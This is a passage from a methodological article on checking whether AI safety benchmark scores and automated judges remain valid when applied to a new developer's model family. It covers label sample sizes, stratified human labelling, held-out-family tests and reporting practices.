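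Developers' own reports were even harder to compare when Kaiyom and colleagues looked at them in 2024, because each developer tended to report a narrow set of benchmarks it had chosen itself. The government institutes that ran the 2026 multilingual exercise had people label the answers, but they broke down their main disagreement rates by language rather than by model.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that basic validation was often missing. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same articles agreed only moderately. The review excluded benchmarks that companies released without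 peer review.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 79% relied mainly on pass/fail rates, 89% used a fixed set of data and 68% tested only single exchanges. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

Both reviews end with checklists, but neither includes a test across model families. Bean and colleagues recommend checking automated scoring for bias and checking whether failures have causes other than the attribute the benchmark is meant to measure. Yu and colleagues list 37 items, including agreement between judges and people, but they use "invariance" to mean that a score works the same way in different settings of use. A benchmark could satisfy all 37 items even if nobody had compared its judge's errors on two developers' models.

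One guideline that directly addresses model families is Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, written for research on the internal workings of models. It rules out claims about other architectures until someone has tested whether the instrument works on them. In its example, a classifier trained on one small model has to do better than chance on another. That is a weak requirement for a safety score, because a judge that misses 40% of a new family's unsafe answers can still do much better than chance.

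*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure for every model is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement, although evaluators often assume that the same prompts and the same judge make a comparison fair. For example, an evaluator could use a well-tested judge for one family and human reviewers for another and still get comparable failure rates if both methods are accurate.

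### State the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, recommend starting with the claim and then asking what evidence it needs. They distinguish claims about a construct, such as the tendency to refuse, from claims about a criterion that an evaluator can observe directly, such as a count of failures. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers based on this framework, also starts by identifying the exact claim.

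Salaudeen and colleagues count generalisation to new settings as external validity, the closest concept in their framework to transfer between families. They also note that the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A score that works differently in a new family could therefore affect a developer's legal duties as well as a customer's choice.

An example benchmark by Yu and colleagues shows why the wording of a claim matters. They estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol in conversations with US teenagers about suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. Both models gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5%, and the estimates differ mainly because the researchers assumed a 59% platform share for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The comparison may help a health agency decide where to act first,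 but it doesn't show that Claude answers such questions better.

The evaluator should also decide how large an error is acceptable. If a buyer would choose differently only when two models' failure rates differ by at least five percentage points, an error of one point is tolerable. Setting this limit before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from adjusting it to fit them.

### Read the answers

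Reading a sample of the new family's answers can reveal problems that can't be identified from statistics. The evaluator should check how the models decline, whether they add standard warnings, whether a length limit cuts answers short, and whether refusals come from the model or from a filter. The evaluator should also separately review answers that the judge could not grade.

A sample of 100 random answers is a reasonable start. A habit that appears in 3% of all answers has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97^100) of appearing at least once in the sample. The sample should include every kind of prompt, since a habit may be common in answers to medical questions and absent elsewhere.

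Readers should also check whether the new family's unsafe answers match the hazards they are counted under. Ghosh and colleagues point out that AILuminate assigns each unsafe answer to the hazard of its prompt, although an answer to a defamation prompt may contain no defamation and instead help someone commit a crime. If a new family often fails in this way, its total score may be right while its scores for individual hazards are wrong.

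### How many answers should people label?

Suppose people label 300 of the new family's answers and the judge agrees with them every time. The largest error rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the judge makes no errors on 300 of the new family's answers, the 95% upper bound on its overall error rate is about 1%. But if 5% of the family's answers are unsafe, the sample contains only about 15 unsafe ones. Even with all 15 labeled correctly, the upper bound on the share of unsafe answers the judge misses is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%.

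The next table shows how many unsafe answers the judge must label without a miss to rule out a given miss rate. The last two columns show the size of a random sample that would contain that many unsafe answers on average.

| Miss rate to rule out | Unsafe answers needed | Random sample if 5% are unsafe | Random sample if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 580 | 2,900 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
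| 1% or more | 299 | 5,980 | 29,900 |

These are minimum numbers. If the judge misses three of 59 unsafe answers, the estimated miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound is about 13%. Comparing two families takes more labels. If the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in one family and 80% in the other, the evaluator needs about 200 unsafe answers from each family to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

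Published checks can be much smaller. In their example benchmark, Yu and colleagues compared the judge with an expert on 30 answers, and the two agreed exactly on 77% (95% confidence interval about 59% to 88%). The benchmark covers models from three companies, so the sample averages ten answers per company, too few to show whether the judge agrees with the expert equally often for each company.

### Finding enough unsafe answers

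Random sampling wastes most of the labels on safe answers, so the evaluator should select more of the answers that are likely to be unsafe. The sample should also include answers that the judge did not flag, because any unsafe answers it missed are among them. A second, stricter judge can help find the missed ones.

Suppose a new family gives 5,000 answers. The main judge flags 300 as unsafe, and the stricter judge marks another 400 as doubtful. People label some answers from each group without seeing either judge's verdict or the developer's name.

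| Group | Answers | Labelled by people | Found unsafe | Estimated unsafe answers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the main judge | 300 | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| Doubtful | 400 | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| All others | 4,300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |

The judge flagged an estimated 240 of 320 unsafe answers, or 75%. People labelled a third of the answers the judge flagged but half of those it didn't, so each label has to be weighted by the number of answers it represents. Without that weighting, the result would be 80 of 120, or 67%, which is too low.

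The third group could still contain unsafe answers, since finding none among 300 is compatible with a rate of 1%, or about 43 among the 4,300. In that case the judge would have caught only 240 of 363 unsafe answers, or 66%. Even so, the 600 labels include 120 unsafe answers, compared with about 38 expected in a random sample of the same size.

The evaluator could also collect unsafe answers by attacking the model until it complies. This yields many examples, but they may lack the apologies and warnings that mislead judges in ordinary use. A judge could therefore recognise these answers and still miss the unsafe ones the model gives in ordinary use.

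If the judge's accuracy differs between families, the evaluator can correct each family's failure rate using the judge's error rates on that family, provided those error rates are estimated precisely enough. Otherwise, comparing the families on human labels alone is safer.

### Repeat the test under other conditions

To predict how a model will behave in a particular service, the evaluator should repeat the test with that service's system prompt, software and languages, and check whether the model families' scores change by similar amounts.

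Suppose a model from a familiar family refuses 85% of 400 prompts when tested directly and 81% inside the service's software, while a model from the new family goes from 95% to 83%. The new model's lead shrinks from ten points to two. The two drops differ by eight points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points if the four results are independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluator should report both conditions and base the purchase on the results inside the service's software. With only one model from each family, the result is weak evidence about other models from the same developers.

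Evaluators should check the attacks with particular care because they may work better on one family than another. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval in which adapting the attack raised the success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others. A new family may therefore resist a fixed set of attacks developed on older families simply because those attacks suit it poorly.

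Multi-turn tests raise a similar problem, since another model, the auditor, often plays the user. *When No Benchmark Exists* found that a very capable auditor pushed even the safer models' scores so low that the differences between them disappeared, while a weak auditor put too little pressure on them. A much stronger new family might need a stronger auditor. The evaluator would then have to retest the older families too, because scores from different auditors are not comparable.

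For openly available models, the evaluator can also repeat that study's comparison between the original models and copies whose refusal has been disabled. If disabling refusal lowers the score sharply in Qwen but hardly at all in the new family, the score may not track refusal in the new family. The disabling method may instead have worked badly, so the evaluator should read the altered models' answers before attributing the result to the benchmark.

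### Run a held-out-family test

A held-out-family test simulates applying a score to a new developer's models. The evaluator builds the score without one family, then checks whether it works on that family.

1. Remove every model of the chosen family, along with models that others derived from it by fine-tuning, merging or training on its answers.
2. Use the remaining families to fit everything that the data influence, including the items' difficulties and discriminations, the choice of items for a short test, and the judge's instructions and thresholds.
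3. Freeze all of these and write down the largest acceptable error.
4. Estimate each left-out model's trait from half of the items, predict its results on the other half, and compare the predictions with the actual results.
5. Put the family back, leave out another, and repeat.

The evaluator also needs a baseline, because predictions for any new model contain some error. A good baseline is the error for individual models held out while the rest of their family stays in the calibration. If that error is three points and the error for a left-out family is four, most of the four-point error is not due to the change of family.

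Checking only the total can hide a failure. In this hypothetical example, the second half of the test has 200 items.

| Kind of prompt | Items | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Usual error for a new model from a familiar family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dangerous request | 100 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Dangerous request inside a story | 50 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Request for copyrighted text | 50 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
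| Total | 200 | 40 | 40 | 5 |

The predicted total is exactly right, but the family fails direct requests more than twice as often as predicted. An evaluator who had set an error limit of five percentage points for each kind of prompt would conclude that the calibration does not transfer. The limit should apply to failure rates as well as rankings.

Like invariance and DIF tests, this design can't detect a bias that affects every item equally, because step 4 estimates the trait from the new family's own answers. To detect such a bias, the evaluator needs an outcome that doesn't depend on the judge, such as failures that human reviewers find in longer conversations. The evaluator fits the relationship between score and outcome on the other families, then checks, without refitting, whether it predicts the outcome for the left-out family.

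The number of families limits what the test can show. If six families each pass when left out, the formula for labels gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, on the chance that the next family fails. This bound is optimistic because it assumes that the six tests are independent and that the next developer resembles the previous ones. A good record is stronger evidence about a new developer that trains models in the usual way than about one that uses an unfamiliar method.

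### Check items, then decide what to publish

An evaluator can test individual prompts for DIF only if both families have many models, and a new developer may have just one or two. With so few models, it is more realistic to compare predicted and actual failures for each category of prompt, as in the table above. If enough models exist, DIF tests can show which prompts within a category cause the difference.

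When the kinds of prompt behave differently, separate scores are usually more informative than a total. Yu and colleagues list refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 on which GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B are nearly tied overall, at 71.9% and 70.9%. On sexual content, however, GPT-4 Turbo refused 65.3% of prompts and Llama 80.2%. Yu and colleagues then weight each failure rate by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots:

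calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Sexual content made up 5.93% of requests in WildChat, so the formula gives about 206 such failures per 10,000 requests for GPT-4 Turbo and 117 for Llama. These figures assume that models respond to real requests as they do to the test prompts, and users of another service may make different requests.

If the family fails a check, the evaluator should withdraw only the claims that depend on that check. For example, if the held-out-family test fails, the evaluator can still publish how many prompts each model failed, as long as human labels support the count, but should not claim that a difference in counts shows a difference in the tendency to refuse. If the judge check fails, the evaluator needs to correct the counts before publishing them.

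*When No Benchmark Exists* proposes a minimum set of facts to publish with any comparison, including the prompts, the scoring rule, the versions of all the models involved, the number of repeats, the margins of error and an explicit list of claims that the score does not support. An evaluator could also list the model families on which people have checked the judge, and the number of unsafe answers they labelled from each. Readers could then see whether the evidence covers the model in question.

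### What an outside evaluator can do

Someone with access only to a model's public interface can run several of these checks, but others require data or deeper access that developers rarely provide.

| Check | Claim it supports | What the evaluator needs | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers | All claims | The interface | Revise the scoring rule and rescore every family |
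| Human labels | Any count of failures | The interface and the benchmark's judge | Correct the rates or use human labels |
| Other conditions | Predictions about a service | The interface and the service's software | Report each condition separately |
| Disabled refusal | That the score tracks refusal | The model's weights | Do not interpret the score as refusal |
| Held-out family | That the calibration transfers | Item-by-item results from several families | Recalibrate or report only counts |
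| DIF | That prompts work alike | Item-by-item results from many models per family | Review the prompts and separate the scores |
| Outcomes in use | Predictions about users | Records of real conversations | Do not use the score to predict harm |

An evaluator with a large enough budget can get item-by-item results by testing other developers' models directly. Running 400 prompts on 30 models gives 12,000 answers, which a research group can manage, but developers may already have withdrawn some of the older models. The interface can also change without notice, so Yu and colleagues recommend recording the access point, date, settings and system prompt for every run.

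HELM Safety makes these checks easier by publishing its transcripts. Benchmarks with confidential prompts could still release a table of passes and failures, with a code number and category for each prompt. Outsiders could then run held-out-family and DIF tests without seeing the prompts. Checking the judge requires the models' answers, which the table would not include, so the benchmark's operator would have to commission human labels for each family and publish the judge's error rates.
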